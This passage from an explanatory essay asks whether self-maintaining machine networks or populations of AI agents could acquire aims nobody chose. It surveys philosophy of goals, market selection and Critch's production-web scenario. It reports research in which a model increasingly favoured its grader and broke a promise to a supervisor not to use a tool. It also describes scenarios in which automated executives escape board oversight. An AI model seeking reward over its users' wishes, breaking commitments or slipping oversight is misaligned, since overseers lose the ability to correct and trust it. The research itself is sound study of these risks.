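Even so, deliberate founding has better support than accident or drift as the way the first firm without human beneficiaries might arise. People have already paid for agents with no job except to keep going, and a president has asked his legislature to allow companies without human shareholders. The evidence for accident is the price of a book, and drift needs a steady pressure that Alexander's hundred layers don't provide. But a founder would create only one firm, which would have to buy its steel and chips from companies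 that people own and that mostly serve people. Drift is more plausible at that stage, because suppliers with enough machine customers could gradually stop depending on human ones.

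## Does maintaining itself give a system a goal?

A network of machines that ran its own mines, power stations and chip plants would need electricity, spare chips and working robots. Theorists of self-production have disagreed from the start about whether a system with such needs also has a goal. Maturana and Varela called living things "purposeless" machines, because they thought that purposes belong to an observer's description of a system and not to the system. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, describes how Varela later changed his mind. In an article published in 2002, after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber argued that life has a purpose of its own.

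### The organisational account

The main defence of that later view is the organisational account of goals. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, gave the central argument, and Mossio and Bich developed it five years later. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The activity of a closed system, one whose constraints maintain one another, helps to produce the conditions that the system needs in order to exist.
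2. The system must therefore behave in certain ways, or it would cease to exist.
3. Those conditions are therefore norms for its activity, and maintaining them is its goal.

"Because they pump blood" is a fair answer to why hearts exist, since the blood a heart pumps keeps the heart itself alive. Each beat helps maintain the heart that makes later beats, so this explanation doesn't require a cause to run backwards in time. Nobody has to choose the standard for whether a heart works well, either. A knife is different because its purpose lies outside it, in its owner's use of it, and it goes on existing even when it is too blunt for that use.

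Mossio and Bich use the same contrast to argue against cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, which defines a mechanism's goal as the range within which it holds some quantity. That definition fits a thermostat and a warm-blooded animal equally well, but a person chooses the thermostat's range, whereas the animal's range is the one in which it can survive.

If the argument works, a closed network of mines, chip plants and repair robots would have the goal of continuing to exist, even though no designer specified it. This is the most direct argument that self-maintaining machines would have goals of their own.

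The argument that self-maintenance gives a system a goal may be missing a step, because it also seems to apply to a candle flame. A flame vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and stays hot enough to keep burning, so its activity helps to produce the conditions it needs. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues accepted that flames and hurricanes have closure and therefore norms. They denied only that the parts of such systems have functions, since all the parts contribute to a single pattern. Mossio and Bich later denied that flames have closure, but left open whether a flame might still have a minimal kind of goal. If a flame does have a goal, then finding that an industrial network has one is not much cause for alarm.

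### Good for whom?

García-Valdecasas offers three objections to theories that derive goals from self-production. He begins with a set of chemicals in which A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set regenerates itself, so it has the main features of autopoiesis except a membrane. Yet he sees no purpose in the process. The reactions only make more molecules of A, B and C, and "the set" is just a name for them.

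The strike-out test comes from the theory of such sets, so the industrial network could pass it and have no more of a goal than a beaker of catalysts. Mossio and Bich could accept that the beaker has a goal if it really achieved closure, since they would then count it as nearly alive.

García-Valdecasas also objects that the organisational account doesn't identify a beneficiary. In his view, acting for a goal means acting for the good of something. Hearts are necessary for both circulation and heart attacks, but only circulation is their function, and he thinks this is because circulation benefits the animal. Mossio and colleagues have a good answer to this example, since heart attacks don't help to maintain hearts and so wouldn't count as their function. But that answer doesn't explain why continuing to exist is good for the animal, or for a network of mines and chip plants.

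García-Valdecasas's remaining objection, drawn from physics, is that self-organising systems tend to use up whatever drives them and so undermine themselves, whereas a living thing limits its consumption. A flame burns its wax, and a hurricane cools the warm sea that powers it. He appeals to a general principle that such systems produce entropy as fast as they can. The principle is controversial, but the examples don't depend on it.

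He prefers the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics, in which a goal appears when two runaway processes restrain each other. In Deacon's model, a set of catalysts produces molecules that assemble into a shell. The shell forms most readily where the catalysts are most active, so it tends to enclose them. This stops the reaction before it uses up all its ingredients. If something breaks the shell where fresh ingredients are available, the reaction starts again and builds a new shell.

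An industrial network would be like the flame if it dug up its best ore as fast as its robots could work. It would be more like the shell if it slowed down as the ore ran short and kept some metal for repairs. Both networks could pass the strike-out test, but only the second would do anything to protect its future. This distinction makes the objection the most useful of the three, even for someone who rejects teleodynamics. There is some reason to reject teleodynamics, because García-Valdecasas builds the good of a beneficiary into his definition of a goal, and it is no clearer why lasting should be good for the catalysts and their shell than why it should be good for the network.

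### From "would cease to exist" to "ought to"

Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, argues against inferring that something ought to happen from the fact that something else depends on it to exist. There would be no rain if the sun didn't warm the sea, but nobody concludes that the sun ought to warm the sea, or that it malfunctions when it doesn't.

A defender will reply that the sun is outside the water cycle and gets nothing back from the rain, whereas the parts of a closed system maintain one another. Corti answers that this only adds more facts about causes and effects. Suppose two enzymes help to make each other, so that if either stopped working, both would disappear. It still doesn't follow that either enzyme ought to do anything.

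He also considers whether some meaning of "exist" could save the argument. If it means that the system produces or maintains a part, that is still a fact about causes. If it means that one cannot conceive of the part outside the system, the "ought" is only the kind found in any definition, as when someone has to have a spouse to count as a husband.

Adding the premise that it is good for closed systems to exist would repair the argument, but that premise is a value judgement, and the account was supposed to derive norms from natural facts alone. Corti suspects that people supply the premise without noticing, partly because they already value living things. Phrases such as "the system must act" also bring human intentions to mind. One could instead define "norm" as a condition of existence and defend the definition by its usefulness in biology.

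Corti's argument seems right, but it matters less for machines than it may for biology. People who worry about a self-maintaining network need to know whether it would act to get chips if the supply failed, not whether it ought to have them. Even with a stipulated norm, the organisational account doesn't settle whether it would act. The catalysts in the beaker also need their ingredients, but they do nothing to get more.

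### Needing something and pursuing it

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) revised the account he had helped write. He argued that the earlier version was unclear about whirlpools and ecosystems, and that it could not explain how an organism selects among different ways of staying alive. It distinguished only between systems that kept producing their parts and systems that died.

He argues that the missing element was regulation, or control over when each part works. A cell has regulation because some of its constraints act on other constraints. For example, a kinase is an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off in response to a signal. On the revised account, a system is goal-directed only if it has closure and makes controllers of this kind, which adjust its activities to circumstances in ways that keep it going.

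Bich borrows the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one, and adds another between having a purpose and pursuing it. A thermostat serves its owner's purpose, while a living cell has its own purpose and pursues it by changing what it does when conditions change. A whirlpool has at most one constraint, so there is nothing for a controller to adjust, and Bich now denies that it has a goal. He is less sure about ecosystems, because nobody has shown that they regulate themselves in this way or that they couldn't.

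Regulation also makes mistakes possible. A system that can do only one thing may break down, but it cannot choose the wrong response.

The invented network of six industries was only a list of what each process needed, with no regulation. Suppose software running on the network's own chips tracks the stock of metal and sends metal to the repair service before the robot plant whenever the tools are wearing out. The network would then meet Bich's requirement, but it would not if a manager outside the network made those decisions.

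Prices are a harder case. A market keeps a network going only if the firms essential to its survival can afford what they need. When metal runs short, its price rises and buyers cut back, which looks like regulation. But the metal goes to whoever pays most, so the robot plant might outbid the repair service until the tools failed.

None of this answers Corti, because a kinase that switches an enzyme on is one more cause, and one can still ask why the cell ought to survive. But regulation would explain why one network responds to a shortage while another runs down, which is the difference that matters to anyone dealing with the network.

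### When is a system an agent?

A system may have a goal without being an agent in the philosophical sense, which is stricter than the sense in "AI agent". In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. It must regulate its interactions with those surroundings, not merely undergo them. It must also regulate them according to norms that arise from its own activity, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

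A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. Individuality would be the hardest for a supply network to meet, because the network has no membrane and any list of its members is partly somebody's choice. García-Valdecasas has a similar worry about the organisational account. He thinks constraints that support one another need not form a single individual unless some further constraint holds them together.

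López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate four properties that people often run together:

- Autonomy: the system rebuilds the constraints on which it depends.
- Goal-directedness: when something disturbs the system, it tends towards states in which it can continue.
- Agency: the system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, by means of an internal organisation that it produces and maintains.
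- Open-endedness: the system can change what it senses, what it is able to do and what counts as success.

A system that maintains itself is autonomous and perhaps goal-directed, but this alone does not make it an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson give the example of synthetic polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce. In their view, the bubbles are not agents unless someone can show that their current behavior depends on an internal anticipation of what might happen later.

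They also call approaches like Barandiaran's too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats return to stable states as well. That objection would be fair to a theory that equated agency with stability, but it seems unfair to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who require the norms to arise from the system's own activity. This requirement already excludes the thermostat.

Living things had to maintain themselves from the start, and elaborate planning came much later. AI systems are developing in the opposite order. An AI purchasing agent can already forecast a chip shortage and order early, though it couldn't make a chip. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow for such cases, because they don't treat their four properties as stages that every system must pass through in order. But they count foresight towards agency only if the system produces and maintains whatever it uses to look ahead.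 Software on rented servers fails that condition however good its forecasts are. That requirement is a drawback for predicting what a system will do, since the forecasts work just as well on somebody else's computers.

### Accounts that need no closure

Three other approaches identify functions, goals or agents without asking whether a system maintains itself.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a part's function by its history. A heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. Hearts also make noise, but selection preserved them because they pump blood. On this definition, a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, so it is easy to say what has gone wrong with it.

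Mossio and colleagues object that we cannot learn from a function of this kind what a part does for its owner now. If chance assembled an exact copy of a heart, the copy would pump equally well but, on this account, have no function. Mossio and Bich add that selection can only work on organisms that already maintain themselves.

On this theory, the first self-maintaining network would have no selected function, however long it lasted, because it would have no ancestors. A program inside it could have one if earlier copies of the program had spread because of something they did. Selected functions depend on this history of copying, which a program can have even if people maintain every computer it runs on.

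Daniel Dennett's approach, set out most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is to predict what a system will do by assuming that it is rational. One works out what the system should believe and want in its position, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. If this works reliably and predicts more than a simpler description would, then for Dennett the system really has beliefs and desires. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what anyone already knows about lecterns. But nobody can easily predict a chess program's moves from its circuits, while predicting that it will protect its queen works quite well.

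By this standard, a network could have a goal even if people did all its repairs. If the best way to predict where new data centres will appear is to treat the whole network as seeking cheap electricity, then it seeks cheap electricity. Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer, since a being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need to mention them. Dennett replied that the pattern is real and that such a being would miss it. The more practical danger is that people see intentions too readily, so treating a network of AI agents as having a goal should have to predict its behaviour better than a list of what each agent's owner told it to do.

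Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), use an experiment rather than an observer's judgement to identify agents. They define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse turns right in a maze because the cheese is there. If someone rebuilds the maze so that turning left leads to the cheese instead, the mouse will learn to turn left. A ball that rolls right because the floor slopes that way will not change direction to reach the cheese.

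In simplified notation, let m be how actions lead to outcomes, and π(m) the policy, or rule of behaviour, that the system follows when m holds. The system is an agent if π changes when m changes. One can find its goal by changing how its actions affect different outcomes and seeing which changes alter its policy. The mouse adapts when there is a change in how its turns affect whether it gets the cheese, but not when there is a change in how they affect the colour of the light in a distant room.

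A simple thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler and left the wiring alone, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on as the room froze. But an engineer would rewire it, so the thermostat and engineer together would pass. The result depends on which parts count as the system and how long it has to adapt.

*E. coli* raises the same problem. It swims forward when it spins its tails in one direction and tumbles when it spins them in the other. If a laboratory swapped these effects, a single cell probably couldn't learn to swim again, though its descendants might evolve to. So on a strict reading, this bacterium, which biologists often use as an example of a goal-directed system, does little better than the thermostat.

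### Five systems compared

In the table below, the company is an ordinary one with human staff. The automated network is the six industries with repair robots, and it runs its scheduling software on its own chips. Most of these authors don't discuss supply networks, so many of the verdicts come from applying their definitions to new cases. For Millikan and Neander, "yes" means that the system has parts with selected functions.

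| Account | Whirlpool | Thermostat | Bacterium | Company | Automated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, 2009 version (Mossio and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps, as part of the economy | Yes |
| Closure, later version (Mossio and Bich) | Undecided | No | Yes | Perhaps, as part of the economy | Yes, if closure is possible outside biology |
| Work for a beneficiary (García-Valdecasas) | No | Only its owner's purpose | Yes | Unclear who benefits | Unclear who benefits |
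| Closure with regulation (Bich) | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, as part of the economy | Yes, because of the scheduler |
| Three conditions for agency (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | No | No | Yes | Depends on its boundary | Depends on its boundary |
| Self-made foresight (López-Díaz and Gershenson) | No | No | Probably | Its staff have it | Only if the scheduler plans ahead |
| Past selection (Millikan, Neander) | No | Only through its designers | Yes | Yes, for routines that spread because they worked | Not the first such network |
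| Intentional stance (Dennett) | No | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it improves predictions |
| Effects of actions (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No, unless its engineers count | Perhaps only over generations | Yes | Yes, if it changes course to reach the same outcome |

Only versions of the organisational account disagree about whether a whirlpool has a goal, and Bich no longer attributes one to it. The company raises a more serious disagreement. A company can plainly pursue profit, and it changes its plans when they stop working, yet it makes almost none of its own equipment and none of its staff. Accounts that start from closure can at best treat it as part of something larger. They may be right about what makes an organism special, but they are a poor guide to which systems will act persistently towards an outcome.

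The accounts may also imply different goals for the automated network. Suppose the scheduler keeps robot production as high as possible and finds a new source of ore whenever a mine closes. The network's goal would be to make robots under Kenton's definition, but to keep itself going under the organisational account. If it turned the last accessible ore into robots and left none for repairs, it would achieve the first goal but fail at the second.

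## How could a network come to pursue something none of its designers chose?

If the scheduler in the six-industry network makes as many robots as possible, the most likely reason is that somebody programmed it to. An aim that nobody chose would need another source. Training might give an agent an aim its makers did not intend, and the network might then spread it. Competition might leave most of the capital with firms that behave in a certain way. Or companies might all keep doing something that each would rather stop, because they cannot agree to stop together.

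### Pleasing the grader

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader checks for and supplying that. As long as the grader rewards only what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it is doing.

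Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. People often confuse this with reward-hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that spun around to collect points. The program steering it was hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model can behave as its developers hoped, but for the wrong reason, for example by refraining from cheating on a coding test only because it expects the grader to catch it.

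To tell the reasons apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote code without any reminder of the documents. The researchers measured how often a copy used a style when the grader liked it and users didn't, then subtracted how often a copy used it when the preferences were reversed. If the rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

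The documents had to include a rival to the grader because, in early trials where they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

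In tests of four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Choices between those other parties changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to everyone.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. With the roles reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot more honest than before, perhaps because they discussed honesty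 so much. The difference between the rates under the two sets is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

These results are strong evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not that it always does. Even in o3, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, any of which could explain the disagreement. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would score equally well in training, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

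### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewards

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how a trait spreads during training. Let s be the amount of the trait in a given answer, and let ω (the Greek letter omega) be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that answer. The average amount of the trait, T, then changes by

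ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. E is an average, and Δs is any change in how much of the trait a given answer is counted as having. For a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, Δs is zero. Biologists call this the Price equation and have used it since 1970 to describe natural selection.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that 60% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. One training step makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely. Flattering answers become 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as likely, so flattery rises from 50% to 52% even though the grader scored only correctness. Flattery can spread this way even if it doesn't help the model get answers right, as long as it is more common in correct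 answers than in wrong ones. A trait that never appears in any answer can't spread this way, however well it would have scored.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model. They gave it arithmetic questions along with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The formula closely tracked changes in how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model. Because the formula is true by definition, the test mainly showed that researchers can estimate its terms from samples.

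Traits that go along with high scores tend to spread, but this doesn't explain which traits go along with high scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) sets out a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits spread. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

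The post *Physics of RL* explains the idea with a toy model. An AI system that never thinks about its grader has to learn a separate skill for each kind of task. But practice at guessing what a grader wants on one task may help on all the others, so each new kind of task can reinforce reward-seeking further. In the simulations, even a rare habit of thinking about the grader took over once the tasks were varied enough. For this to happen, the habit must give an advantage on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker at all, which the post calls probably unrealistic.

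### From one agent to many

Højmark and colleagues also count monitors of deployed models as graders, so in a supply network the grader might be a buyer's acceptance test. A reward-seeking agent that sold bearings would try to supply ones that pass the test, whether or not they last.

Thousands of suppliers' agents may run on copies of the same model, and then every layer would err in the same direction. If each agent had a different quirk, the quirks would partly cancel out, as random errors do in Alexander's hundred layers of suppliers. Shared training could therefore provide the steady pressure that Alexander's argument about drift lacked. Buyers would still notice bearings that broke, so the errors would build up mainly where a test was the only check, or where the buyer's agent aimed only to pass a test of its own.

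### Firms that reinvest everything

Competition can change what a network does even if no agent picks up a strange aim in training. Suppose automated firms that reinvest all their profits hold 1% of the world's capital, and that their capital grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 8%. Each year the ratio of their capital to everyone else's is 1.10/1.08 times what it was the year before. It starts at 1 to 99, so they hold half of all capital after t years, where

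(1.10/1.08)^t = 99

The answer is about 250 years. If they grew by 30% a year against 8%, it would take only about 25.

A higher savings rate alone could explain the slow case. If all capital earns 10%, firms that reinvest everything grow by 10%, and those that reinvest four-fifths grow by 8%. Saving could explain the fast case only if all capital earned 30% and everyone else spent almost three-quarters of their returns. Otherwise, the automated firms must have opportunities that others lack. If people can buy shares in those firms, much of the growth may belong to them.

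Natural selection requires traits that vary, are inherited, and affect survival or reproduction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet these conditions. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour selfish systems that deceive people and gain power.

Today's networks only partly meet the conditions. Agents vary in their instructions and tools, though many run on the same few models. Inheritance is exact when an agent is copied, but a developer who replaces the underlying model may change the agent's behaviour completely. Agents also differ in survival because owners drop those that lose money, but people often override this, as the OpenLife researchers did when they gave their six agents an allowance.

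In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks that a process can meet these minimal conditions and still resemble dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. People decide which AI systems to copy, and they may prefer docile ones. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed freely.

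Selection in a market falls somewhere between selective breeding and natural selection. People choose the agents, but many will choose whichever makes the most money without looking closely at how. The Price equation applies here too, if ω now stands for a firm's capital growth relative to the average and s for some trait of the firm. Any trait that correlates with profit will spread, including traits the owners never noticed.

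*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models how people's rewards select among AI agents. It treats the running copies of a model, or the successive versions of an agent, as a lineage. All the copies face the same conditions at once, so a lineage can die out in a single bad round if every copy does the same thing. Suppose people reward agents for finishing a job in 90% of rounds and for stopping to ask in the other 10%, and discard every copy that did the wrong thing. (These figures are invented.) If a fraction f of the copies always finishes the job, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

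0.9 ln f + 0.1 ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is highest when f is 0.9. Selection would therefore favour a lineage in which a tenth of the copies stop to ask each time, though nobody asked for that mixture.

*Habitats* (2026) goes further by letting the objectives evolve. Each member of the population consists of a reward function and an agent trained on it. The system tests every agent on every reward function. It keeps a reward function if an agent can learn it within a fixed budget and if its own agent does better on it than the others do. The designers wrote this rule but did not choose which objectives would survive. This shows that selection can act on objectives directly, but it isn't an example of a network with its own objective, because each surviving objective belongs to one agent.

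### The production web

A 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how competition might lead to disaster without any one system being to blame. In its scenario, software that advises managers soon does their jobs, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it.

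For a while, people get plenty of cheap goods. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and use digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies don't, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

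Critch tells the story in three versions. Two differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. In the third, the banks automate and keep the companies' business, while countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. All three end the same way, and Critch thinks this is because competitive pressure works as a control loop. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its place.

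Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He chose not to call such processes agents because he thought the term would confuse more than it helped.

In the comments below the post, he described how people would lose control of a single company. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board ends them, even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this.

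Two rival firms may both drop the meetings even if both would prefer that everyone kept them. Suppose each earns 10 if both keep the meetings and 8 if both drop them. A firm that drops them alone earns 12 and leaves its rival with 6. Each firm earns 2 more by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 8 instead of 10. A fine of 3 for dropping the meetings would prevent this, as would an agreement that both firms could enforce, though Critch noted that antitrust law might be an obstacle.

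### Where do the profits go?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, replied that the story leaves out the most important step, an explanation of why the companies in the web would never hand their proceeds over to shareholders. He argued that a company that served its shareholders faithfully would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as possible, and would differ from Critch's companies only in what it did with the proceeds.

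He argued that competition would reward companies for producing, whether or not they valued production for its own sake. If something in the web did value production for its own sake, he saw two possible explanations. One was that individual AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they did not do what the people they worked for wanted. For example, somebody who wanted production only as a means might have handed control to a system that treated it as an end. The other was that some goal-seeker was distributed across the web, separate from any company in it. Critch had not described such a goal-seeker or explained how it would arise.

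Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that it is unsafe to treat alignment very close to 1 as exactly 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it describes a company only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Board meetings are one way to correct them, so dropping the meetings could do more harm than the original errors.

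Christiano answered that an AI system that keeps the board satisfied while moving further from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. If so, the story depends on misalignment, which it was supposed to do without. He seems right about the executive, at least if it would refuse to return the shareholders' money when they asked. But better alignment wouldn't necessarily keep the meetings going, because a perfectly obedient executive would also stop holding them if the board told it to, and the board would have sound commercial reasons to give that instruction.

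Critch also suggested that the parts of rival societies that maximise production might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano countered that an American widget-maker that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose business to firms that sold theirs, so competition would eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But their shareholders would normally gain too, which left Critch without an example of firms that cooperate for the sake of production at their owners' expense.

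Another participant, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would let things go so far. He argued that a few large powers can regulate companies, and that honest AI advisers would warn them if everyone was about to die. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance this century that competition between two or more societies would cause them to lose control over technology and lead to human extinction, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

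At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The concern was that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His worry is about individual systems, where he had also looked for the fault in Critch's story, and doesn't come from being persuaded by the production web.

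### What it costs to keep serving people

Selection would favour companies that spend nothing on people, but it may do so very slowly. Christiano gave the example of somebody who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is a little under a third. He added that taxes already transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

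These assumptions greatly change the earlier example of firms that reinvest everything. Suppose all capital earns 10%, and the owners of the other 99% of capital spend only 1% of their income on people and reinvest the rest, so their capital grows by 9.9% a year. Firms that spend nothing on people would then need about 5,000 years to go from 1% of capital to half.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he thought ignoring human values could give a much larger advantage early on, while several powers were competing to develop advanced AI. His argument has some merit, because people now consume most of what the economy produces. Today's standard of living would take less than 1% of output only after the economy had grown about a hundredfold. But in that early period, people would own nearly all the capital and run the courts that protect it.

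Human supervision could put a company at a greater disadvantage than supporting people financially. A company can set aside 1% of its income for people without slowing down, but it can't wait a day for its board's approval if rivals close the same deal in a second. So competition might push people out of decisions long before supporting them became expensive. The harm would then depend on whether companies kept serving people once nobody was checking, which would depend largely on the goals their AI systems had learned in training.

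### A goal of the whole, or only a drift?

One way to compare these mechanisms is by goal-like persistence, the tendency to return to an outcome by different means after a disturbance. Suppose thousands of agents share an aim they picked up in training. Their developer then replaces the underlying model with one that lacks the aim, and nothing in the network restores it. In that case, many agents had the same goal, but it was not a goal of the network as a whole.

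Selection passes part of the test. If a government confiscated most of the reinvesting firms' capital, the firms would grow back, but only by doing what they had done before. A tax that removed their advantage would stop the drift, but perhaps not for long if new kinds of firm kept appearing. Some might happen to be based abroad, and others might disguise their investments as ordinary spending. Whichever firms avoided the tax would grow, so the network would return to the same outcome by a new route, even though no firm had aimed at it. Selection is therefore only a drift when there are just a few fixed kinds of firm, and it becomes more goal-like the faster new kinds appear.

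Competitive pressure of the kind Critch describes comes closest to a goal of the network as a whole, because it doesn't depend on any particular company. His three versions of the scenario illustrate this but don't test it, since he wrote them all to end the same way. The pressure can also persist despite attempts to remove it. If one jurisdiction fined companies for dropping board meetings, companies based elsewhere would take business from those that paid the fine.

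Even so, the goal would be better described as winning business than as production. Under Kenton's definition, one finds a system's goal by changing what its actions lead to and watching whether it behaves differently. If large customers bought only from companies whose boards still met, companies would bring the meetings back, and production would slow down. They would still be trying to win business, which leads to more production only as long as faster production wins business. This supports Christiano, because the web as a whole would not keep pursuing production after customers stopped demanding it.

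A more durable aim could arise if the mechanisms worked together. For example, training might leave many purchasing agents with a slight preference for expanding capacity, regardless of what their owners wanted. Companies using those agents would reinvest more and gain a larger share of capital, and competition would lead their boards to drop the meetings where someone might have noticed the preference. If customers then changed what they paid for, the agents would keep expanding capacity. Replacing the model would still remove the preference, as long as someone had the authority to replace it and a reason to look for the problem.

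## Have groups of AI agents shown aims of their own in experiments?

Preferences learned in training, selection among firms and competitive pressure could together give a network an aim that nobody chose. Researchers have put groups of language-model agents into games, markets and simulated towns, and many of the groups developed patterns of behavior that no single agent showed. Such a pattern looks more like an aim if it returns after a disturbance. It looks like an aim to keep the group going only if it also helps the group survive. Even then, the pattern may have a simpler explanation in the agents' shared base model, the wording of their prompts or role-play learned from human writing.

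### A preference that no single agent has

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in Science Advances in 2025), tested whether agents could agree on a name without a leader. In each interaction, two of 24 agents were paired at random and each picked one of ten letters as the name. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions and was told to maximise its points, but was not told that it belonged to a group.

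With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won far more often than others.

To find the source of this preference, the researchers limited the agents' choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference even over 10,000 trials. Groups of these agents still favoured M.

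The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed results. An agent that played Q when its partner played M, then switched to M when its next partner played Q, stayed with M on its third turn 55% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent that had switched to Q stayed with Q only 15% of the time. M's share of all choices had risen to 56% by the third turn. As more agents played M, those who chose it matched their partners more often, which reinforced the choice.

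So the group's preference came from how individual agents responded to a history, not from their opening choices. Enough tests of one agent could have predicted it. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) measures how a single agent responds to its neighbours, then builds a group and compares the two. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the way agents update their opinions, and the model approximately reproduces how simulated groups behave. If individual responses are enough to predict a group's behaviour, there is no need to assume that the group also has an aim.

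Flint Ashery and colleagues also disturbed the groups by starting every agent on one letter and adding agents that always played the other. The share of added agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any added agents. This was a kind of return, but it always happened in the same way, through pairs of agents trying to match. The choice of letter also didn't affect whether the group survived.

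### Did the agents already know the game?

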